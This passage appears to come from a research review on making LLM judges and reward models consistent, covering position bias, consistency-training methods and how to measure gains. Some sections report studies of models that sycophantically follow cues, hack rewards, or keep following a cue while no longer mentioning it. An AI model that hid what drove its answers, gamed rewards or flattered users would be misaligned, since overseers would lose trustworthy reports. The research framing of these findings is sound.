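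The expected update depends on the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong verdicts, because adding the same amount to both does not change the update. In the earlier example, that gap is 2.31 within each order and 2 with the joint term alone, so learning should be almost as strong with the joint term. In a more lopsided case, with 15 of 16 verdicts correct in one order and 1 of 16 in the other, the gaps are 4.13 and 2. The joint term then provides about half the reinforcement, which might slow learning but should not stop it.

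Another experiment is evidence against this explanation. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with only a joint advantage. Its swap consistency on MT-Bench was 25.2% before training, 80.6% after ordinary GRPO and 84.2% with the joint advantage. On JudgeBench, the figures were 34.8%, 56.1% and 55.4%. The joint advantage made the model about as consistent as ordinary GRPO did. The two studies used different models and data, so these results aren't conclusive. Still, something specific to the J4R run, such as its settings, seems a more likely cause than the joint term itself.

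EIS-GRPO also makes the advantages larger by adding two terms. In the worked example, the gap in advantage between correct and wrong verdicts is 4.31, compared with 2.31 for ordinary GRPO. Some of EIS-GRPO's lead could come from larger updates, although many optimizers largely cancel changes in scale. Running ordinary GRPO with doubled advantages would test this.

### Losses on chat

The J4R judge got worse at evaluating some kinds of chat. Its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, which covers helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on LFQA, which has long answers to open questions. Its score rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on InstruSum, a test of summaries.

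These losses probably came from the narrow training data, which contained only mathematics and logical reading questions. Xu and colleagues didn't run a judge trained with ordinary GRPO on the same chat tests, so the consistency method could also have contributed. When they started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that was weaker at judging, all three scores rose by 4 to 12 points. Developers who already have a good chat judge therefore run a greater risk of making it worse, and should include chat pairs in the training data or at least in the tests.

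Xu and colleagues present EIS-GRPO as a way to train judges to ignore any irrelevant change, including paraphrased instructions, but they trained and tested judges only on changes in response order.

### Rewarding agreement separately

The algorithm of Zheng and colleagues, PA-GRPO, combines its joint advantage with a reward for agreement between the two orders. A verdict earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, then another 1 if it matches the verdict in the other order and −1 if it doesn't. Leaving out small adjustments for length and format, the totals are:

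| | Same response chosen in both orders | Different responses chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −2 |

PA-GRPO rewards a consistent wrong verdict as much as an inconsistent correct one. J1's consistency reward is stricter, since it gives nothing when the judge picks the wrong response in both orders. But PA-GRPO gives more feedback on hard pairs, where the judge may rarely be right in both orders.

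Zheng and colleagues trained only on Chatbot Arena pairs for which Llama 3.1 8B had changed its verdict when the order was swapped. Compared with ordinary GRPO, PA-GRPO raised that model's swap consistency on MT-Bench from 80.6% to 88.0% and its consistent accuracy from 65.4% to 71.7%. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose from 28.2% to 32.4%. The joint advantage and the agreement reward each produced smaller gains when used alone.

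Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model, but some of that improvement probably has nothing to do with position. The untrained model's accuracy on JudgeBench was 35.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable verdict.

In PA-GRPO training, a swap changes both a response's position and its letter, because the response shown first is always called A. Zheng and colleagues also tested each change separately, by exchanging the letters without changing the order, or by reversing the order while each response kept its letter. The table shows how often the trained Llama model kept its choice.

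| Benchmark | Letters only | Order only | Both, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |

On PreferenceBench, consistency was more than 20 points lower when only the letters or only the positions changed. The judge seems to have learned to handle the exact change used in training without learning to ignore letters and positions in general. The other benchmarks don't show this pattern. Without matching results for the untrained model, it isn't clear how much the training helped with either change alone.

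In another test, position and letter bias stayed about the same under a reworded prompt. That prompt also told the judge to ignore order and labels, which makes the test easier. Zheng and colleagues didn't test cues unrelated to order or labels, and list the preference for long responses as an open question.

### Judges of images, and agreement between judging modes

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) applies an agreement reward to a judge of images and text. The judge first describes the images, lists the claims in each response and checks the claims against its descriptions. It then evaluates and scores the responses. To test consistency, the training program swaps the responses, swaps every reference to them in the judge's notes, and deletes the evaluation and scores. The judge writes the evaluation and scores again, and earns an extra reward if it still prefers the same response.

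This takes less compute than a full second evaluation, but it can miss order effects in the earlier stages. If the judge examined the first response more carefully when writing its notes, the swapped notes will still favor that response, and the judge will pass the test.

Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the judge chose response A about twice as often as B during training, although each was correct equally often. Afterwards, it chose them almost equally often. The overall preference for A had largely disappeared, but many verdicts could still have changed with the order if the changes toward A and toward B balanced out. The final judge, trained from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, reached 77.0% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The main results don't include a version trained without the consistency reward, so they don't show how much the reward contributed to that accuracy.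 They also don't include tests of any cue other than order.

FairJudge, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also aims to prevent the conflicts between a judge's scores and its pairwise choices that were common in *TrustJudge*.

### Training on many cues at once

Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, trained models on all 12 of its cue types, including position. For cues such as length or a confident tone, they kept the preferred response unchanged and had GPT-4o write additional bad responses that contained subtle errors and displayed the cue prominently. GPT-4o then checked that the preferred response was still better, and they removed the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check.

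They first gave an LLM judge a short round of supervised training on reasoning written by GPT-4o, then trained it with GRPO. They trained a reward model with a loss that compares the preferred response with all the bad ones at once. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the cue examples. The bias sensitivity rate is again the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when a cue favors the worse response.

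| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with cues | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| LLM judge, no cue examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| LLM judge, cue examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Reward model, no cue examples | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
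| Reward model, cue examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% | 71.3% |

The cue examples cut the bias sensitivity rate by about half for the LLM judge and by more than half for the reward model. But both models were then about 5 points more accurate with the misleading cues than without them. A model that ignored the cues should do about equally well either way. These models may instead have learned to penalize the cues, as with RewardExplainer's targeted pairs.

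The benchmark's filtering may also have made the altered pairs easier, but this is probably too small an effect to explain a 5-point gain. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less accurate with the cues than without them. Adding the cues to good responses would show whether the trained models penalize the cues.

The main test uses the same 12 types of cue as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the models would ignore a new type. RM-Bench uses different data, but its style changes overlap with the length and formatting cues in training. The cue examples raised the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench by 3.8 points but, despite this overlap, lowered the LLM judge's by 2.5.

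## Does consistency training remove a cue or only weaken its effect?

In the most detailed experiments so far, consistency training weakened a cue's effect without eliminating it. The trained models still followed the cue when it appeared somewhere new in the prompt, and the same internal components still carried its influence to the answer. Correct cues lost about as much influence as misleading ones. These models answered multiple-choice questions rather than judging responses, so the results apply only partly to judges.

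### Four tests of removal

Suppose a judge no longer reacts to the sentence "90% of people prefer response B" after training. It may have stopped using claims about popularity, or only learned to ignore that sentence in that place. The table lists four tests of how broadly such a fix generalizes.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result if the fix passes |
|---|---|---|
| New forms and places | Rewords the cue or moves it | The cue still has no effect |
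| Internal pathway | Resets the components that carried the cue | The reset corrects few of the remaining errors |
| Selectivity | Makes the cue point to the right answer | The model still follows it |
| Later training | Fine-tunes the model on unrelated data | The cue's effect doesn't return |

A model that has stopped using a cue altogether will fail the selectivity test, because it can't benefit from the cue even when the cue is correct. Which is better, selectivity or complete removal, depends on whether the cue ever carries useful information.

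### A cue can stay readable without affecting the output

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier, to look for a cue in a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the model represents the cue, but the model's output may not depend on it.

Suppose a reward model's final activations are two numbers. One measures quality, and the other is 1 for a response with bullet points and 0 for plain text. The score is

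quality + w × bullets

Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 to a response's score for using bullet points. If training lowers this bonus to 0, bullet points no longer affect the score, though a probe can still detect them perfectly. If training only lowers it to 0.1, bullet points can still decide a comparison between two responses whose quality differs by less than 0.1. A test that only uses pairs with large differences in quality would miss this effect.

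Some methods also train the model to keep the cue out of its internal representation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) does this with information about length, sycophancy or format. An unbiased score doesn't require removing this information, and the model may need some of it, for example to check whether a response kept to a requested length.

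To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its output changes. In patching, they replace some activations with the values recorded when the cue was absent.

### What each method matches

The four methods in this section all train on pairs of prompts, one with a cue such as "I believe the answer is B" and one without it.

| Method | What it matches | How training works |
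|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Output tokens | Fine-tunes the model on the cued prompt, with its own answer to the uncued prompt as the target |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Residual activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next | Pulls the activations on the cued prompt towards the original model's activations on the uncued one |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | Attention patterns | Penalizes changes in how much each attention head draws on each token |
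| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | Answer rates | Rewards answers that bring the rate of the cued answer closer to its rate without the cue |

BCT is the oldest of the four. ACT comes from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). If h is the activation at one layer and token, and h₀ is the original model's activation there without the cue, ACT minimizes the average of

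‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(uncued prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Matching every token made training unstable.

AttCT comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026). An attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 100%. If a head gives option B 10% of its attention without the cue and 60% with it, AttCT trains the model to bring the 60% back down.

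RMCT comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The model answers both prompts many times. Let p be the rate at which it gives the cued answer with the cue, and p₀ the rate without it. Each answer to the cued prompt earns

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if it is the cued answer and 0 if not. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a cued answer earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer earns 0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates meet.

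None of these methods requires correct answers to train on. They all use the model's behavior without the cue as the standard, even when that behavior is wrong.

### Do the methods learn the same fix?

Irpan and colleagues began with a patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Users suggested wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the model's activations on the prompt with those from the same prompt without the suggestion, the figure rose to 86%. Replacing them at a single layer raised it to only 65%, so the cue must affect the answer through activations at more than one layer.

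In five trained models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, and BCT didn't lower accuracy on questions without a cue. All the test cues named wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models would still follow cues that named correct ones.

BCT and ACT seemed to work differently inside the model. On Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT increased the distance between cued and uncued activations, which ACT is designed to reduce, and that ACT barely improved the quantity that BCT optimizes. Gautam and colleagues also found that ACT and AttCT shifted a model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. But blocking the shift at a middle layer removed nearly all of the effect of every method, including BCT, so they all acted through the same channel. Methods that shift activations in different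 directions can also still fail in the same situations.

### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods on the same data. They wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The training cue was a suggested answer placed before the question, and it was wrong on about 80% of the 1,213 training questions.

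The study measured two rates. Harmful-cue following is the share of questions, among those the model gets right without a cue, where adding a wrong cue makes it give the cued answer. Helpful-cue following is the share of questions, among those the model gets wrong without a cue, where adding a correct cue makes it answer correctly.

All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT reduced harmful-cue following by at least three quarters, while ACT and AttCT reduced it by about half. The table shows Llama's results on the trained cue and five other types of cue, such as a planted earlier answer or worked examples with wrong labels.

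| Method | Fall in harmful-cue following, trained cue (points) | Average fall, five other types (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20.4 | 0.05 |
| ACT | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| AttCT | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| RMCT | 51.3 | 23.3 |

RMCT transferred best to new types of cue on both models, but much of its advantage on Gemma came from a new bias. The trained Gemma model answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will resist most cues that name another letter. After adjusting for this, Gupta and colleagues found that RMCT did no better than BCT on new types of cue for Gemma, but kept its lead on Llama.

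None of the training methods reduced the influence of wrong cues without also reducing that of correct ones. One comparison used questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, and added either a correct cue or a cue naming another wrong option. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. Training reduced both rates by similar amounts. Depending on the method, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

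This test is demanding because a model that doesn't know the answer has little to check a cue against, so it may not be able to tell a correct cue from a wrong one. A model could still be selective across questions by resisting cues when it is confident and following them when it isn't. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared how much helpful and harmful following fell over all questions and cue positions. They counted a fix as selective if harmful following fell by at least 5 points and helpful following fell by no more than half as much. Helpful following instead fell by 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as harmful following, except with BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because harmful following barely fell.

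Some loss of this kind is likely, because a model can satisfy all the training objectives by ignoring the cue. Even when a training cue was correct, the BCT target gave a different answer on 144 of 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

### The fix fades when the cue moves

Gupta and colleagues also placed the cues before the question, just before the answer options, just after them, or at the very end of the prompt. Training usually reduced the cues' effect a lot when they came before the options, but only a little when they came after. With cues at the very end, ACT and AttCT reduced how often both models followed harmful cues by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than it had before training.

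Cues placed after the answer options might simply be stronger, so the researchers compared cues that the original model had followed at similar rates in both positions. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options, but only 17% when it came after them. For these cues, position mattered more than wording, since new wordings made little difference when the cue came before the options.

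RMCT's effect on Llama depended much less on where the cue appeared. The share of harmful-cue following it removed was 23 points lower when the cue came just after the options than when it came before the question. For the other three methods, the share was 83 to 87 points lower.

### The same attention heads still carry the cue

In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues had found a small set of attention heads that carries cues to the answer. Some, called reader heads, draw on the cued letter just before the model answers, and others, called writer heads, produce much of the cue's effect on the answer. To test whether training had removed this pathway, the researchers looked at cases where cues still caused errors in the trained models and reset these heads to the values they had without the cue.

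Resetting these heads corrected 60% to 91% of those errors, about the same share as in the original models. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The trained models therefore still had a working pathway from the cue to the answer.

This test provides less evidence about the cues the models had learned to resist, because it covers only cases where the training had failed. Most of the remaining errors also involved types of cue that were not in the training data, so it isn't very surprising that those cues still affected the models in the same way as before.

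Gupta and colleagues looked for the fix by copying the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either block before the pathway reproduced 49% to 73% of the fixes, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Training therefore seems to have reduced how much of the cue reached the pathway. In Gemma, the reader heads gave the cue about a fifth less attention on items that ACT and AttCT had fixed, but at most 2% less on items where the cue still worked.

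A fix of this kind could also explain why position matters. Each token can be influenced only by the tokens before it, so a cue at the front can affect how the model processes the question and every option. A cue after the options can affect only the tokens that follow, including the answer, and training was less likely to change this shorter path. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

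For BCT on Llama, by contrast, copying the layers after the pathway reproduced a quarter of the fixes, although this estimate comes from only one training run. The experiment couldn't locate RMCT's fix because RMCT also trained weights that the researchers didn't copy.

### Changing the training data

If the fix isn't selective because the targets don't depend on whether a cue is right, better targets might help, and Gupta and colleagues tried two. Bayes-BCT shifts the target towards the cued answer, as if the cue were right with a chosen probability r. Using the correct labels, gold-gated BCT keeps targets that are right, corrects wrong ones when the cue is right, and drops the rest. A further version, response-only BCT, trains only on the answer and leaves out the general instruction data they had mixed in.

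| Version, on Gemma | Fall in helpful following divided by fall in harmful following |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BCT | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 1.06 |
| Response-only BCT | 1.15 |

A selective fix would have a ratio of 0.5 or less. Bayes-BCT and gold-gated BCT preserved more helpful cue-following than ordinary BCT, but also more harmful cue-following. One problem with Bayes-BCT may be the choice of r, because treating the training cues as right 80% of the time, when they were right only about 20% of the time, would have made some targets follow wrong cues.

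Placing the training cues at all four positions made BCT work on cues at the end of the prompt for both models. But on Llama, it halved BCT's effect on cues at the front, and the model's following of helpful cues fell more than with any other version. Varying the training data can therefore make a fix apply more widely without making it more selective.

As a control, the researchers trained models on the same targets without any cue in the prompt. On Gemma, this produced two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, so some of BCT's effect there did not depend on seeing cues. On Llama, it made the model follow cues more.

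### Does the fix survive later training?

Gupta and colleagues next fine-tuned each model for 125 steps on harmless instruction data, and cue following rose in all of them. On Gemma, the four methods lost 19% to 45% of their improvement on the trained cue. On Llama, ACT lost 62% and AttCT lost 54%.

The original models also followed cues more after this fine-tuning. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the losses on Gemma were within the variation between training runs. The largest remaining loss on Llama was 16%, for ACT, and its margin of error included zero. So there is no clear evidence that these fixes are especially fragile, but a developer who fine-tunes a model after consistency training may still lose much of the benefit.

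### How firm are these results?

Gupta and colleagues wrote down 27 predictions, and only 14 held. They correctly predicted that every method would reduce helpful-cue following and that the same heads would still carry the remaining errors on Llama. They also predicted that the fix would fade after the options for every method on Llama, but RMCT was an exception. Writing predictions down makes it harder to claim later that a surprising result was expected, but nobody outside the project can confirm when these were written. Several analyses, including the comparison of correct and wrong cues on the same questions, had no such predictions.

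The study tested two small models that answered without written reasoning, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. Each method also kept most of its original settings, so the ranking could reflect those settings. The lack of selectivity is better supported than the ranking, because it appeared with all four methods on both models.

### When the model is already wrong without the cue

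Consistency training assumes that the behavior without the cue is worth copying. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it isn't. They trained open models to have one of four faults, creating 108 "model organisms", then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT.

Sycophancy usually got worse, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced it. ACT raised the rate of sycophantic answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT result could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, who started with normally trained models that mostly gave sound answers when no cue was present. The models in this experiment were already sycophantic, and Africa and Mani explain that even the models' answers to uncued prompts often contained this fault, which training then copied.

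ACT and BCT cut reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behavior that varies between prompts and strengthens behavior that stays the same.

The fault most similar to a judge's bias was a spurious correlation. The models rated restaurant reviews after training on data in which the word "ambiance" was associated with particular scores. Consistency training reduced this fault in about half of 173 runs. None of the methods had a clear effect, so consistency training is not a dependable way to remove a cue that a model has learned from its training data.

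In the same way, training a judge to agree with itself across orders and wordings gives it no reason to stop preferring long responses.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

BCT trains a model to reproduce a whole response, including the reasoning. That response was written without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. BCT therefore penalizes the model for mentioning the cue, even to reject it. Imran and colleagues worried that this would lead to obfuscation, where a model stops mentioning a cue that still influences it.

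Researchers used BCT and RMCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on that cue and five others. For questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the cued one, they counted how often the response mentioned the cue. BCT substantially reduced mentions of the trained cue and, on average, of the other five. RMCT, which rewards only the final answer, reduced mentions of the trained cue on GPT-OSS-20B but didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of the five new cues.

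Mentions of a cue can fall without obfuscation. The researchers sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some answers switched by chance. As a method weakens a cue's effect, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, and the model has less reason to mention the cue in those cases. This can't explain the whole result, because on GPT-OSS-20B, mentions of the five new cues fell even though BCT didn't significantly reduce switching on them.

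If consistency training made judges mention a cue less often without reducing its effect, it would worsen an existing problem. Judges' explanations already omit most of the source and date labels that change their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) measured both whether such labels changed verdicts and whether the judges' explanations mentioned them. Running that test before and after consistency training would show whether the training reduced the labels' effect on verdicts or only how often judges mentioned them.

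RMCT's advantage comes with heavy sampling. It used 64 training questions, compared with BCT's 2,048, but drew 256 responses to each, or 16,384 in total.

### Training with cues that are right half the time

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers instead of agreement. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on questions that included a claim such as "90% of people choose B". The claim was right half the time, so neither following nor opposing it raised the model's reward on average.

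The balance between correct and wrong claims matters because a version trained only on wrong claims learned to reject whatever the claim recommended. Training raised the share of its answers that stayed the same after a wrong claim was added from 63.6% to 84.2%, but lowered the share for correct claims from 90.4% to 71.2%. With balanced training, the shares were 80.0% for wrong claims and 89.7% for correct ones.

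The models that Zhou and colleagues trained on JudgeBiasBench's cues may have learned to penalize those cues in the same way. Putting each cue in good and bad responses equally often should remove that incentive.

The full reward is less neutral than the data. The model gets 1 point for a correct answer, plus *a* if it resisted a wrong claim. It loses *a* for following a wrong claim and *b* for rejecting a correct one. If there are two options and the model has no idea which is right, following the claim scores (1 − *a*)/2 on average and opposing it scores (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, following scores 0.25 and opposing scores 0.5. Opposing scores higher whenever *b* is less than 2*a*, so the reward itself could make a model contrary.

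The results for correct claims show whether it did. The next table gives accuracy on 432 test questions from new subjects and 246 validation questions from the subjects used in training.

| Questions | Model | No claim | Correct claim | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Before training | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| Test | After training | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| Validation | Before training | 66.2% | 71.3% | 63.3% |
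| Validation | After training | 80.8% | 78.3% | 68.7% |

On the test questions, consistency training seems to have reduced the effect of wrong claims but not of correct ones. Correct claims still raised accuracy by about 7 points, while the drop from wrong claims shrank from 7 points to 1. The validation questions don't show this pattern. Correct claims raised accuracy on them by 5 points before training but lowered it slightly afterward, and the drop from wrong claims grew from 3 points to 12. Accuracy without any claim also rose a lot on both sets, so much of the improvement came from answering better in general.

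Training the model to resist popularity claims also helped it resist some other content, such as irrelevant information, but not the effect of option order. When the correct answer was the second of two options, accuracy on the test questions fell from 47.7% to 40.9%. When it was first, accuracy was 90.4%. Wang and colleagues list judging as future work, but a pairwise judge also chooses between two options, so training it to ignore popularity claims probably won't fix its position bias.

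### What carries over to judges

Whether a judge should ignore a cue depends on how often the cue is right. Suppose the judge's own reading gives response A a probability p of being better, and a cue that is right with probability r favors B. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the log-odds for A should be

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(r / (1 − r))

When the order is randomized, the response shown first is better half the time, so r is 0.5 and the second term is zero. Position is then not evidence of quality, and a judge loses nothing by ignoring it. Selectivity is therefore not a useful test for position bias.

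A source label, by contrast, can carry information about quality. Suppose that in some setting, the response labeled as an expert's is better 70% of the time. If the judge's own reading gives response A a 60% chance of being better and B has the expert label, A's chance should drop to 39%, so the judge should choose B. If the judge starts at 90%, A's chance should drop only to 79%, and the judge should still choose A. Length and layout can carry information too. A judge trained to ignore all of these cues will make more mistakes on close comparisons wherever they predict quality.

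That loss may be worth accepting in reinforcement learning, because a policy can add length, bullet points or a false claim of expertise to any response, and the cue then stops being informative. The cue is more likely to stay informative in evaluation, where nobody is optimizing responses against the judge.

Order also differs from a suggested answer because every prompt has to show the responses in some order. BCT, ACT and AttCT would have to treat one order as the standard, and would copy whatever position bias the judge has in that order. RMCT can instead take how often the judge prefers a particular response in each order and pull the two rates towards their average. Matching how often it answers "A" would train it to keep choosing the same position when the responses are swapped.

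The results on moving the cue suggest that a judge that resists a source label above the responses may still follow one below them. Judges trained to ignore response order can have a similar problem, as the PA-GRPO judge did on PreferenceBench when only the responses' letters or only their positions changed.

Less is known about the internal pathway. Gupta and colleagues studied attention heads that carry a hint to an answer letter, but a preference for longer answers or for the first position may use a different pathway. *Judge Circuits* found components that several kinds of judgment share, but did not compare models before and after consistency training. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) offers a possible starting point. It examined seven judges and found directions in their activations associated with biases such as verbosity and deference to authority. Measurements along these directions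 predicted judges' failures on three new benchmarks with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could reset a judge's activations along these directions after consistency training and count how many of its remaining errors disappear.

### Evidence from judges and reward models

No study discussed here has run all four tests on a trained judge. The nearest evidence on selectivity comes from corrections that don't retrain the judge. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) split RewardBench by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. Two existing corrections for length often raised accuracy where the shorter response was better and lowered it where the longer one was. As in the question-answering models, correct uses of the cue disappeared along with the wrong ones. The paper's own method, which edits activations,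 improved accuracy where the shorter response was better without lowering overall accuracy, so this trade-off can sometimes be avoided.

Instructions can cause a similar loss. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges to ignore features such as source labels and citation formatting in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. The instruction reduced the bias but could also make the judges less able to tell better responses from worse ones. Citations are difficult because a judge has to ignore how they look but still check whether they support the response.

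Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on trained judges, but it covers only part of one test because they used the same types of cues in training and testing. They didn't move the cues or fine-tune the judges again afterwards. They describe bias in LLM judges as "far from solved".

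## How should gains in consistency be measured?

A rise in swap consistency doesn't show whether training has improved a judge or only made its mistakes more regular, because a judge that always prefers the longer response is as consistent as one that is always right. Developers also have to measure accuracy and check that the judge still reacts to changes that matter.

### How consistency and accuracy are related

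Suppose a judge compares each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and has to pick a winner both times. Let *a* be the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders, *b* the share it judges correctly in only one, and *c* the share it judges incorrectly in both.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Swap consistency | a + c |
| Flip rate when the order changes | b |
| Consistent accuracy | a |
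| Average accuracy over both orders | a + b/2 |

A judge that is right in only one order has flipped, so b equals 1 − swap consistency. It follows that

average accuracy = consistent accuracy + (1 − swap consistency) / 2

The next table applies this to three invented judges. Each recognizes the better response on 40 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 60.

| How the judge guesses | Swap consistency | Consistent accuracy | Average accuracy |
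|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first response | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Picks at random each time | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Picks the longer response, which is better half the time | 100% | 70% | 70% |

All three judges are equally good at telling the responses apart, but their consistent accuracy ranges from 40% to 70%. If average accuracy doesn't change, consistent accuracy rises half as much as swap consistency does.

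### How much of J4R's gain was better judgment?

Xu and colleagues trained the J4R judge on both orders of each pair. They report consistent accuracy and swap consistency but not average accuracy, which can be calculated from the identity because their prompt didn't allow ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so their percentages can also be converted into the number of pairs with each outcome.

| JudgeBench | Before training | After training |
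|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 172 pairs | 199 pairs |
| Right in one order | 109 pairs | 66 pairs |
| Wrong in both orders | 69 pairs | 85 pairs |
| Consistent accuracy | 49.1% | 56.9% |
| Average accuracy (calculated) | 64.7% | 66.3% |

Consistent accuracy rose by 7.7 points, but average accuracy rose by only 1.6. The judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 43 fewer pairs. The number of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 27, and the number it got wrong in both orders rose by 16. If the judge had simply started guessing the same way in both orders, each of these two counts would have risen by about 21.

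The same calculation changes how some of the other training methods compare. Ordinary GRPO on duplicated data, run for twice as long, raised consistent accuracy on JudgeBench by 2.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 1.9. On ReasoningJudgeBench, supervised fine-tuning lowered consistent accuracy by 4.7 points but raised average accuracy by 1.0, close to the 1.4-point gain from J4R's own method.

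J4R's training can still help a developer who discards every pair on which the verdict depends on the order. The developer would keep 81% of pairs instead of 69%, and the judge would be right on about 70% of the kept pairs, nearly the same as before training (71%).

A gain of 1.6 points is 11 verdicts out of 700, which could easily be chance. The identity would not hold exactly if some outputs contained no readable verdict. The calculation also can't show whether the judge relied on better reasoning or on a cue such as length to settle the pairs it previously flipped on. J1's consistency reward similarly raised consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness but not average accuracy.

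### A smaller drop can come from a lower starting point

Researchers often measure robustness as the drop from clean to transformed accuracy. The drop also shrinks when clean accuracy falls, and a reward model that gave random scores would have no drop at all. The reduction in the drop has two parts:

reduction in drop = rise in transformed accuracy + fall in clean accuracy

Only the first part is an improvement. The table splits Wu and colleagues' results this way for their ordinary reward model and the one they trained to give paraphrases similar scores. The last column, also calculated from their figures, gives the share of inputs that would have to resemble the transformed ones for the paraphrase-trained model to be more accurate overall.

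| Subset | Reduction in drop (points) | Change in transformed accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7.4 | +4.3 | −3.1 | 42% |
| Chat Hard | 7.9 | +3.6 | −4.2 | 54% |
| Safety | 3.4 | −2.2 | −5.7 | None |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | +3.2 | −1.7 | 35% |

On Safety, accuracy fell on both the original and the transformed inputs, so the smaller drop between them was not an improvement. On Chat, more than half of the reduction in the drop came from higher accuracy on transformed inputs. The simpler method of adding paraphrases as extra examples reduced the Chat drop by only 3.1 points, but 2.5 of those points came from higher accuracy on transformed inputs. A developer who expects mostly clean inputs might prefer the simpler method.

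Clean accuracy can fall because a model has stopped using a shortcut. If it no longer relies on the answer format that gives away the correct answer in RewardBench's mathematics problems, it will score lower without becoming worse at mathematics. Wu and colleagues similarly treat accuracy on transformed items as the better guide to quality, because a model could do well on the original items by memorizing them. They also point out that a robustness score should be reported with a quality score.

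### Repeatable, biased and hard to compare

Between March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They predicted in advance that at least one judge would combine a repeatability above 0.95 with a strong position bias, meaning that the share of its verdicts favoring the first response differed from one half by more than 0.10. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

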